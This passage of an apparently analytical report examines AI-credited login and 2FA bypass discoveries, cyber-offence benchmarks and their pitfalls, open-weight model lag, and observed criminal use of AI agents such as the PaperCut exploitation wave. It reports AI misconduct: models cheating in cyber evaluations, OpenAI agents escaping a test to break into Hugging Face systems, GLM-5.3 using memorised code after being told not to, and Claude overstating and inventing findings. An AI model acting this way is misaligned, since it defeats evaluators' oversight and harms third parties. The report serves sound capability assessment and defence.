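These agents find login and permission problems more often than the two entries suggest. When GitHub published *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, its team had reported more than 80 flaws and disclosed about 20. Many allowed one user to log in as another or read another user's private data. GitHub's search tool is open source, so outsiders can run it on old versions of Rocket.Chat to see whether it finds the password flaw again. A second discovery would support GitHub's account of the first, unless the model had learned of the flaw in training.

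### The Gogs bypass

The closest known parallel to the May case is a flaw in Gogs, an open-source program for hosting code on one's own server. Gogs gives users recovery codes in case they lose their second factor, but it did not check that a code belonged to the user logging in. Someone who knew a victim's username and password could therefore get past the victim's second factor, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2025-64175 Detail*, 2026).

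The Gogs flaw is almost certainly different from the one in the May case, because Gogs is not a system administration tool and its fix was public three months before Google's report. In both cases, the software was open source, the code ran without crashing, and the attacker needed a valid password first.

GitHub's *GHSA-P6X6-9MX6-26WJ* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's report of a 2FA bypass to the developers of Gogs. Its timeline includes the entry "Discovered via GPT5", dated August 2025. OpenAI then reproduced the bypass on the latest version and reported it on 6 August. The flaw had been in Gogs since the program first gained 2FA in April 2017. Version 0.13.4 fixed it, and the advisory became public on 6 February 2026. GitHub gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.7 (high).

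OpenAI wrote that it had confirmed the flaw with a proof of concept and a "sanitizer". A sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer would not have detected the flaw, because the program made no memory error, so the confirmation must have come from the proof of concept, in which the login succeeded when it should have failed. The intended rule was also easy to infer, since a recovery code is meant for one person's account. Finding this flaw was therefore probably easier than deciding whether a deliberate exception to 2FA was a mistake.

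The flaw was demonstrably real and defeated 2FA, since outsiders can compare the code before and after the fix. The claim that GPT-5 found it is only asserted, because OpenAI has not published a record of the search. OpenAI is in a better position to know than Google was in May, because it ran the model itself, while Google had to guess from the style of a script. But OpenAI also sells the tool it credits. Its product announcement lists the flaw among Codex Security's discoveries, while the advisory names only GPT-5. Both accounts could be true if an early version of Codex Security was running on GPT-5.

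The Gogs software is public, so researchers could use version 0.13.3 and a model trained before February 2026 to run the test that Google's secrecy prevents in the May case. Nobody is known to have published such a test.

OpenAI's announcement also lists a second Gogs flaw, CVE-2026-25242, which it describes only as an "unauth bypass". It does not mention a second factor.

### Accounts from Reflectiz and Hacktron

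*An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a login flaw on the website of an unnamed insurer with millions of users. The account comes from Reflectiz, which sells AI security testing, and the article's links to the company carry a "sponsored" tag. Reflectiz says the insurer authorised the test. Reflectiz's AI agent examined the site and flagged that the login might not tie one-time codes to the customer's registered contact details. The agent had a code sent to an inbox it controlled and used it to log in. Its safeguards then stopped the test, and Reflectiz reported the flaw to the insurer.

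Reflectiz described the agent as working "on its own", but people had arranged the test and built the safeguards. An attacker would have needed certain customer identifiers. The account does not mention a password, so the code may have been the only proof of identity the site required. In that case, the agent bypassed a one-time code but not two-factor authentication. No CVE exists, which is normal for a flaw in one company's website. Neither the insurer nor any independent tester has publicly confirmed the claim. It is plausible because this kind of mistake is well known, but it has only been asserted.

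The security company Hacktron, whose agent found the BeyondTrust flaw, described a more complicated attack. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) wrote that on 25 July they took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They first used a memory error in an image library to take control of OpenAI's public help forum, which ran on Discourse software. They then reached the employees' accounts through a flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system, which let people use their OpenAI accounts on the forum. To prove their access, they proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code.

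AI's role is clearest for the image library. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the copy installed with Discourse, and it found that some security fixes were missing. They said they found the sign-on flaw through their own research into AI companies over several months. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, to chain the two flaws. The model may have helped combine two known flaws into one attack, so the report is not evidence that a model found the sign-on flaw.

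Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report and paid $6,500 for the flaw on its side. OpenAI pointed out that its reward programme excluded testing on the forum. Outsiders can check the image flaw, because Discourse published an advisory on it, but not the sign-on flaw, which was in OpenAI's private systems. A second factor would probably not have protected the employees, since the attack relied on people who had already signed in to the forum.

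### Counting 2FA bypasses credited to AI

The Gogs flaw is the only CVE from 2025 or 2026 found for this report whose public record credits a model with finding a 2FA bypass. The search covered four keyword searches of the web in early December 2026 and the lists that Anthropic and GitHub publish, but not a whole vulnerability database, so the true number may be higher.

A full database search would also miss cases unless somebody read the reports. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64175* (2026), the official entry for the Gogs flaw, lists its method of discovery as "UNKNOWN". Credits are also inconsistent. A search for "OpenAI" in CIRCL's *Contributors*, an index run by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, returns 38 different names, including the company's research team, its products, individual employees and a partner firm.

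A credit to an AI company does not prove that AI found the flaw either. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists fuzzing and audits among its methods as well as AI. Several other credits are just as hard to interpret:

- The Vikunja advisory credits a company called aisafe.io but does not mention whether AI found the flaw.
- Aikido, a security company, credits its own research feed with a flaw in Better Auth, a login library. The library could issue working session cookies before a user had completed 2FA. Its developers have fixed the flaw.
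- Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) credits a named researcher and "Project AESIR" without explaining what either did. The flaw is fixed and did not involve a second factor.

People were finding 2FA bypasses during the same period. Wiz's *CVE-2026-32246* credits a researcher, e1024x, with finding one in tinyauth, a program that adds a login page to other software. According to authentik's *GHSA-qgqp-xh8r-v73r*, two people reported a flaw in authentik, another login system, that could send a second-factor code to an attacker's address. Reflectiz described nearly the same mistake. They may have used AI without mentioning it, but their discoveries still further weaken Google's argument from the type of flaw.

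Each grade in the table below applies to the claim that the flaw was real. Every claim that AI found a flaw is only asserted, because it rests on the finder's own account.

| Case | Second factor involved? | AI's part | People's part | Confirmation | Fix or CVE | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gogs recovery codes | Yes, after a valid password | GPT-5 found it | OpenAI reported it | Gogs's developers fixed it | Fixed, CVE-2025-64175 | Demonstrated |
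| Rocket.Chat password check | None mentioned | GitHub's agent found it | Two employees verified it | Rocket.Chat fixed it | Fixed, CVE-2026-28514 | Demonstrated |
| Rocket.Chat administrator access | None mentioned | Claude found it | A researcher verified it | Rocket.Chat rated it critical | Fixed, CVE-2026-29198 | Demonstrated |
| Rocket.Chat file deletion | No | Mythos Preview found it | An outside firm reported it | The firm and Rocket.Chat rated it high | CVE-2026-48929 | Demonstrated |
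| Supabase sign-in codes | No | Claude found it | Anthropic's team checked it | Supabase patched it | Fixed | Demonstrated |
| FreeRDP and Craft CMS | None mentioned | Claude found both | Anthropic reported them | Public advisories | CVE-2026-73241 for FreeRDP, an advisory for Craft CMS | Demonstrated |
| Outline suspended users | None mentioned | GitHub's agent found it | GitHub reported it | Public CVE record | CVE listed | Demonstrated |
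| Second Gogs flaw | None mentioned | Codex Security found it | OpenAI reported it | Public CVE record | CVE-2026-25242 | Demonstrated |
| OpenAI sign-on flaw | Not directly | Helped to chain it with another flaw | Hacktron's team found it | OpenAI, by Hacktron's account | Fixed, by Hacktron's account | Asserted |
| Three Supabase second-factor flaws | Yes, after theft of a token or session | Claude found them | Anthropic published them | No outside confirmation known | No CVE listed | Asserted |
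| Insurer's one-time codes | Unclear, the code may be the only proof | Reflectiz's agent found and tested it | Reflectiz reported it | Reflectiz only | No CVE | Asserted |
| Login bypasses in Anthropic's April post | Yes, skipped along with the password | Mythos Preview found them | Not described | Anthropic only | Unpatched in April | Asserted |

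## How exploit-writing ability is measured

Counts of real flaws, such as the 271 that Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox, are a poor basis for comparing AI models because searches differ in target, budget and team. Researchers who want a fairer comparison use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program usually marks. A benchmark's designers choose what to give the model and what to count as success, and both choices can change a score enormously.

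### Five kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the organisers of a hacking competition hide a short secret text, the flag, inside a deliberately weak program, and a contestant who breaks in can read it. Cybench contains 40 such puzzles from four professional-level competitions. Marking is easy because a flag is either right or wrong. But every puzzle has a weakness that the organisers planted, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a program that has no usable flaw.

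Other benchmarks start from known flaws. CyberGym covers 1,507 of them. For each flaw, the model reads a description and writes code that makes the program crash, which is easier than writing an exploit. The crash counts only if the same code does not crash the patched version of the program.

CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with known flaws, and the model has to use each flaw to achieve one of eight results, such as reading private files. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards points for 16 capabilities, and a model that runs code of its own choice gets all 16. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and gives no partial credit.

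Tests of whether a model can discover flaws use known ones, because nobody can write an answer key for flaws that no one has found. Some researchers plant flaws in open-source code. For SCONE-Bench, Anthropic collected 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model gets only the contract's code and has to both find and exploit the flaw. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

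The fifth kind, a cyber range, is a simulated computer network that an agent has to attack from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a range called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Ranges test planning and persistence as much as exploit-writing, because an agent that gets stuck at one step may never reach the next.

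Epoch AI compiled most of the scores below in June 2026. The ExploitBench results come from Anthropic's own tests, reported in October in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). AISI ran its own ranges, and *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the number of runs on the newest, Zero Energy.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Scores |
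|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A weak program | Reading the flag | Mythos Preview near the maximum (June 2026) |
| CyberGym | A description of the flaw | A crash that the patch prevents | Opus 4.6 74%, Mythos Preview near the maximum (June 2026) |
| SCONE-Bench | The contract's code | An exploit within eight attempts | Mythos Preview 100% (June 2026) |
| ExploitBench | A description, with normal defences on | Running code of its choice | Mythos Preview 56 of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 50 of 410 (October 2026) |
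| CyScenarioBench | A simulated network | The complete attack | Mythos 5 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, Opus 4.8 16.6% (June 2026) |
| The Last Ones | Access to a weakly defended network | All 32 steps | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 runs, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 (May 2026) |
| Zero Energy | Access to a better-defended network | Recovering an administrator's scrambled password | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none (December 2026) |

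### What the model is told

In April 2024, Richard Fang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* ("one-day" is another word for N-day). They tested an agent running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions.

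With only 15 flaws tested, the true success rate with descriptions could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The drop without them is still too large to be chance, since a model that exploits one flaw in 15 is unlikely to have a true rate above 32%.

Critics objected to the word "autonomously". The security researcher Chris Rohlf pointed out that public exploits for these flaws were easy to find and that the agent could search the web, so it may have copied an exploit instead of writing one. Outsiders could not easily check this, because the researchers did not publish the agent's instructions. Every other model they tried in the same set-up failed on all 15 flaws, which suggests that using whatever was online still took some skill, but doesn't show that GPT-4 worked out the exploits itself.

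The two scores correspond to different claims about the May case. When a model is given a description of the flaw, the test measures whether it can write an exploit (the fourth claim). Without the description, the test also measures whether the model can find the flaw (the third). GPT-4 did well with descriptions and very poorly without them, so in 2024 it would have been reasonable to guess that a person had found the flaw that a criminal's AI-written exploit used.

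Models now find flaws in widely used software without being given a description, as Mythos Preview did in OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Working from the code alone, it also exploited every SCONE-Bench contract that its testers tried. OpenAI tests its models on 34 of the CVE-Bench applications without giving them a description or the source code.

A patch can help a model even more than a description, because it points to the mistake. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it built working exploits from eight of them without help. From 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from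 fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

These results are good evidence that AI can write exploits quickly, but weak evidence that it finds the flaws, because defenders had already found and fixed them.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of exploiting a particular flaw on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, the model has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 runs and needs 149 runs to reach 95%.

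At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs an average of 50 runs per success. AISI's longest runs with Opus 4.6 cost about $85 each, so a success at that rate would cost about $4,250.

Scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare because they allow different numbers of attempts. Epoch AI's Cybench figures are based on one attempt per task, SCONE-Bench figures on eight, and figures for OpenAI's own ranges on sixteen. By the same formula, a model with a 5% chance per run on every task would score 5% with one attempt, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 had five attempts at each flaw, and only 40% of its individual runs succeeded.

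A few failed runs are weak evidence that a model can't complete a task. When AISI tested models on Cooling Tower, another of its ranges, Mythos Preview completed three runs out of ten and every other model completed none. But a model with a 2% chance of success per run would fail all ten runs 82% of the time, and a model with a 26% chance would still do so about 5% of the time.

Real runs are not independent, however. They share the same model and usually the same instructions, so whatever makes one run fail tends to make the next one fail too. An average success rate can hide this. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of all its runs on a benchmark of 100 flaws. If it has a 2% chance on every flaw, 50 runs at each should exploit about 64 of them. But the average would also be 2% if the model always exploited two of the flaws and never the other 98, and then no number of runs would exploit more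 than two. The 64% figure is therefore an estimate for a flaw the model is able to exploit, and the chance for a flaw it consistently misunderstands may be close to zero.

Testers can make runs less alike by giving each agent a different file or hint. Criminals who don't care which product they attack have more chances than a test on a single program suggests, because a model's blind spot may protect one program but not another.

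Testers must also separate successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark can check each submitted flag against the correct one, but a search for unknown flaws has no known answer to check against, and 50 runs may produce one real finding and 20 confident reports of flaws that don't exist. Reported memory errors can be checked automatically by whether the program crashes, but someone has to try each claimed 2FA bypass with a test login and judge whether it breaks the intended rule.

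### Tests that became too easy

Most older benchmarks can no longer distinguish the best models. AISI keeps a suite of short tasks, such as breaking into a single program, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this length had doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend.

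AISI could not tell by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the limit on how much text the model could process. The expert times are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

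Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The replacements are bigger, closer to real attacks, or both. ExploitBench and ExploitGym require working exploits, whereas CyberGym accepted a crash. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, created FrontierCyber, which uses real targets.

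AISI published results from Zero Energy, its own replacement for The Last Ones, on 1 December 2026. The Last Ones imitated a weakly defended network with a planted route to the goal. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months building a better-defended network for Zero Energy, with no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete way in, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

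Two models, both from OpenAI, completed AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. Twelve successes in twelve runs are too many to be explained by luck alone, though they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

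A misconfigured router gave the agents an easier start than AISI intended. They could reach internal servers directly, as if they had already broken into the outer part of the network, though they still had no passwords. AISI plans to fix this and to test starts from both inside and outside the network.

### Why a score can be too high

The router error is one of several reasons why success in a test may exaggerate what a model could do to a real victim.

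Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no staff watching for intruders, so nobody would interrupt a 15-hour attack that a security team could notice after ten minutes. Its builders had also turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. AISI's older ranges had even fewer defences. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can evade a capable security team, though he thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British organisations on their own.

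Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more limited success for one of the same models, which consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of real targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. The results need not conflict, because "hardened" can mean very different things. AISI's network was more hardened than The Last Ones but lacked protections that a careful organisation would leave on.

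As in Anthropic's tests on old flaws, a model may recall an answer from its training instead of working it out. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached.

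Cutting off internet access does not solve this problem, because the model can still reproduce code it has memorised. Forbidding it to do so may not work either. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Closed models also rely on memorised code.

Finding a flaw by comparing a program with a remembered version is still useful to an attacker, but it is a problem for a tester. Real zero-days have no earlier clean copy to compare with, so a high score on planted flaws may not carry over to them.

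An automated grader can give credit for the wrong result. Anthropic found that leading models can crash more than 95% of the programs in CyberGym if any crash counts, including crashes from flaws other than the one described. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym's instructions don't make it clear enough that only crashes from the described flaw should count.

ExploitGym has a language model judge whether each exploit used the intended flaw, because a model may capture the flag in some other way. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the share of captured flags obtained through the intended flaw ranged from 36.4% to 83.1% across models. Ranking models by flags alone could therefore give a different order than ranking them by exploits of the intended flaw. An exploit of another flaw may be more impressive, but it does not show whether the model can exploit the intended one.

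Agents also cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test that summer escaped from it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Why a score can be too low

Some tests have a maximum score that no model could reach. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of takeover that counts as success. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a model that exploits 292 of the 898 flaws scores 50% instead of 32.5%.

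Tests with small token budgets also understate a model's ability. Companies charge for models by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, and testers usually cap the number of tokens per attempt. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks and had ten security professionals provide human completion times. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, the same model could complete half of those that take 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

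AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. It allows up to 100 million on its ranges and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. Results also depend on the software around the model. Tests that use a simple set-up with basic tools are easy to repeat, but criminals who spend weeks improving their tools may get more from the same model. AISI noted that a person steering the agent could improve its results on Zero Energy, but it did not measure by how much.

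A company may train its model to decline requests for exploits, or block them with a separate filter. Because a refusal scores the same as a failed attempt, these safeguards can make a capable model look weak. AISI therefore tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure ability, but it does not show what the public could get the same models to do.

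Refusals mattered little for the downloadable models. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, sometimes declined a task and then accepted it on a later attempt. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Understated scores are the greater danger when judging the May case. A low score in early 2026 doesn't rule out that a public model helped the criminals, because the testers may have stopped too early.

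### Login tasks and second factors

Epoch AI lists roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks and describes none of them as scoring 2FA bypass. Individual puzzles or applications in them may involve a second factor, but no published score on the list measures 2FA bypass separately. A smaller or newer benchmark may test it.

CVE-Bench comes closest to testing 2FA bypass. One of its eight accepted results is logging in as an administrator without authorisation, which is also what the criminals in the May case wanted. This result counts whether the model skipped the password check, stole a session or reset the account, and whether or not the account had a second factor. Success is therefore evidence that a model can exploit a flaw in a website's access control, but only indirect evidence that it can defeat 2FA.

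The capture-the-flag collections and AISI's short tasks also include attacks on websites, but AISI publishes scores by difficulty, not by type of flaw. The security company XBOW runs a private benchmark of web exploits, but Epoch AI could not confirm any details about it beyond the scores. Zero Energy used single sign-on, which lets staff reach several systems with one login. Help Net Security's list of Zero Energy's main protections doesn't mention a second factor, and the agents' goal was a scrambled password, so their success does not show that they could bypass two-factor authentication.

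A proper test would use old versions of programs with known 2FA flaws, such as Gogs before its fix, and give the model a valid username and password but no second factor. To pass, the model would have to obtain a fully logged-in session using a method that fails on the patched version. Researchers would run the test once with a description of the flaw and once without, to separate the ability to find a flaw from the ability to exploit it. They would also need enough flaws that were first made public after the model's training ended. Few 2FA bypasses have been disclosed, which may be one reason nobody is known to have built such a test.

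The strongest benchmarks, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyberGym, are a poor match for the May flaw because they mostly cover memory errors, which are much harder to exploit than a skipped login check. A high or near-zero score on ExploitBench may therefore not reflect how well a model finds hardcoded exceptions to a login rule.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Criminals can use a company's model through its website, where the company may refuse requests or close accounts. They can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own computers, where nobody can monitor or withdraw it. The time open-weight models take to match company-run models therefore indicates how long defenders have before criminals can use today's best abilities without supervision.

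On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. It compared the score of GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, with earlier scores of closed models. The index combines the results of many benchmarks. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months, and AISI found one of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

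The lag AISI estimated depended on the type of task. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short tasks. On the range The Last Ones, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gave the range result less weight because it has few ranges and because an agent may stall on one either for lack of hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

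The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. But in its full assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

Individual benchmarks can show a much smaller or larger gap than the index. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 took full control in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as many as Mythos Preview (56), which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3's release. CAISI (2026) and AISI had tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on the same benchmark in July. It took full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

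Those two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Mythos Preview's 56 successes in 410 attempts average about six per round of 41 flaws, less than a third of what the best closed models achieved in the government test. The government testers may have used stronger models or allowed larger budgets. Until both teams publish results for the same model under the same conditions, the near-tie between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is weak evidence that the lag has almost vanished.

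Irregular's tests suggest that memorised code may also inflate GLM-5.3's results. But Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. These attacks are harder to complete from memory alone.

Lower prices narrow the practical gap. AISI estimated that a full-length range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only with tasks that V4-Pro can sometimes do, and on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model seven months older.

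AISI warned that the lag recorded up to early 2026 does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. According to Diario TI, Haigh forecasts that open-weight models will reach the level needed for Zero Energy during 2027.

The models relevant to the May case are those criminals could have had by early May. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out too late. DeepSeek V4-Pro was available, and AISI rated it about equal to Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. OpenAI credits GPT-5 with finding the Gogs 2FA bypass in August 2025, three months before Opus 4.5 came out. If that is correct, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone could download, was probably good enough to find at least an easy flaw of this kind.

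## What attackers have been seen doing with AI

Benchmark scores estimate what a model could do for a criminal. Outsiders depend on the companies and agencies that investigate attacks to learn what criminals have actually done, and each kind of investigator sees only part of an attack.

### What each investigator can see

A company that runs an AI model can read what its users ask, but it seldom sees what happens afterwards on a victim's computer. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing an encryption key and the address of a server the group used to control its malware. Both helped Google disrupt the campaign. Attackers also lie in their prompts. A China-linked group claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest and got answers that Gemini had previously withheld. Google noted that the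 same questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant.

A provider's records can also point to the wrong person. In 2026, Mandiant responded to several cases in which criminals broke into an organisation's cloud account and ran AI models at its expense, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. Criminals resell this access, so the person typing a prompt may have no connection with the account that pays for it.

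Incident responders, who examine a victim's systems after a break-in, can often work out which flaw the attackers used and what they took. But they usually see the finished exploit and not any AI conversation that produced it, so they have to infer what role AI played unless the attackers left an agent's files behind.

Attackers sometimes leave one of their servers open to the internet. Whoever finds it can read the tools, settings and stolen data, though the files may not show which tool was used for which theft. Investigators also run decoys that record attacks, including failed ones.

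AI's role in an attack counts as observed when investigators have the prompts, the agent's settings or its logs, and as inferred when they have only the finished code. Even when investigators have observed AI's role, the public may have only their assertion of it, because they rarely publish all their records.

### From AI in malware to AI agents

Google's report of November 2025 was mostly about malware that queries a language model while it runs. Google listed five malware families with new AI features and had seen attackers use three of them. One was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. It queried Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, for Windows commands that would collect documents and information about the computer, then ran the commands it received. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

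PROMPTFLUX, one of the two experimental families, was meant to evade antivirus software by having Gemini rewrite its code. In the samples Google examined, the developer had disabled the self-update function, and the malware could not break into a network.

AI's role in both cases was observed, because the malware contained its requests to the models. But this kind of malware runs after the attacker has got it onto a computer, so neither case shows that a model found a flaw or got anyone past a login.

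In the same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an agent built on Claude for espionage. The agent carried out 80 to 90% of the attack, according to Qualys' *Zero-Day Zero* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells vulnerability management. The agent wrote exploits, moved through victims' networks and copied out data, using open-source tools and known flaws instead of zero-days. Anthropic observed this in its own records and acknowledged that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results.

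Security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out the server addresses and file fingerprints that would have let other defenders look for the same attack. Without them, Anthropic's own account is the only evidence for the percentage. Qualys also repeated a claim that the agent had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had corrected ten days earlier to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

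Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, writing deceptive messages and developing malware. In May, it went further in its report on the 2FA exploit, saying that AI had helped criminals obtain a zero-day.

In its next report, published on 8 September, Google did not build on that claim. It wrote that it "has not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets", according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. It had seen attackers give AI several connected tasks at once, as in a mass credential theft campaign that took less than six hours. It also saw them use models to turn public disclosures into N-day exploits, which they refined in test environments before use.

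The same report describes two Chinese espionage groups. One used Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target, choose an action and carry it out. The group got no further than trying to build it, and Google shut down the accounts and other assets involved. The other group switched between Claude, Gemini and Codex to write exploit scripts and deceptive emails and to fix errors, and used them alongside ordinary hacking tools.

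Hultquist made a broader claim in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*: "We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity." That may be right, but it covers everything from translating an email to finding a zero-day, so it doesn't help estimate how often attackers use AI to find zero-days.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave a DeepSeek model orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent listed targets and their weaknesses, obtained exploit tools and started attacks without further help. However, the attacker achieved the confirmed impact by exploiting systems manually. Calling the hacking campaign autonomous would therefore be accurate but would mislead most readers about what had worked.

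### PaperCut: one pair of flaws, two waves of attacks

PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026, it warned customers that attackers were breaking into PaperCut servers. The attackers had combined two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, that let someone without an account get past the login, change the server's settings and run code on it. PaperCut reproduced the flaws with help from a university's security team and released emergency patches on 28 August, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026). The article doesn't mention any use of AI.

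On 31 August, after PaperCut had released its patch, someone who was probably a Russian speaker used AI agents to develop exploits for the same flaws, according to GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet attacks through a network of decoys. Its timeline starts at 14:44 UTC, when the attacker created an empty workspace. The attacker then downloaded PaperCut's advisory and the software from before and after the patch, and searched for public exploits. Someone who already had the zero-day exploit would have had little need to do this, so different people were probably behind the second wave.

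Over the next four hours, the attacker compared the versions, tested exploits and built a practice network. The attacker first broke into a real organisation, in Australia, at 18:39. The next morning, hundreds of agents started on a prepared list of targets and got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the evening of 2 September, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers. GreyNoise identified 395 of the affected organisations, in 48 countries.

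The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software that lets a model run commands and edit files, but they used a model from DeepSeek. The safeguards OpenAI trains into its own models therefore did not apply.

The attack still involved people. According to GreyNoise, quoted in SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, most tasks were autonomous, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". At one point the system prompted the attacker for permission to continue. The attacker had also drawn up a list of 28 countries to avoid, but the agents did not follow it reliably. By GreyNoise's country figures, 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in those countries, including nine in South Africa.

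The agents collected credentials in 280 of the 440 cases, but they became domain administrators, with control over a whole Windows network, at only 12 organisations. In at least one case, a commercial web firewall kept them out.

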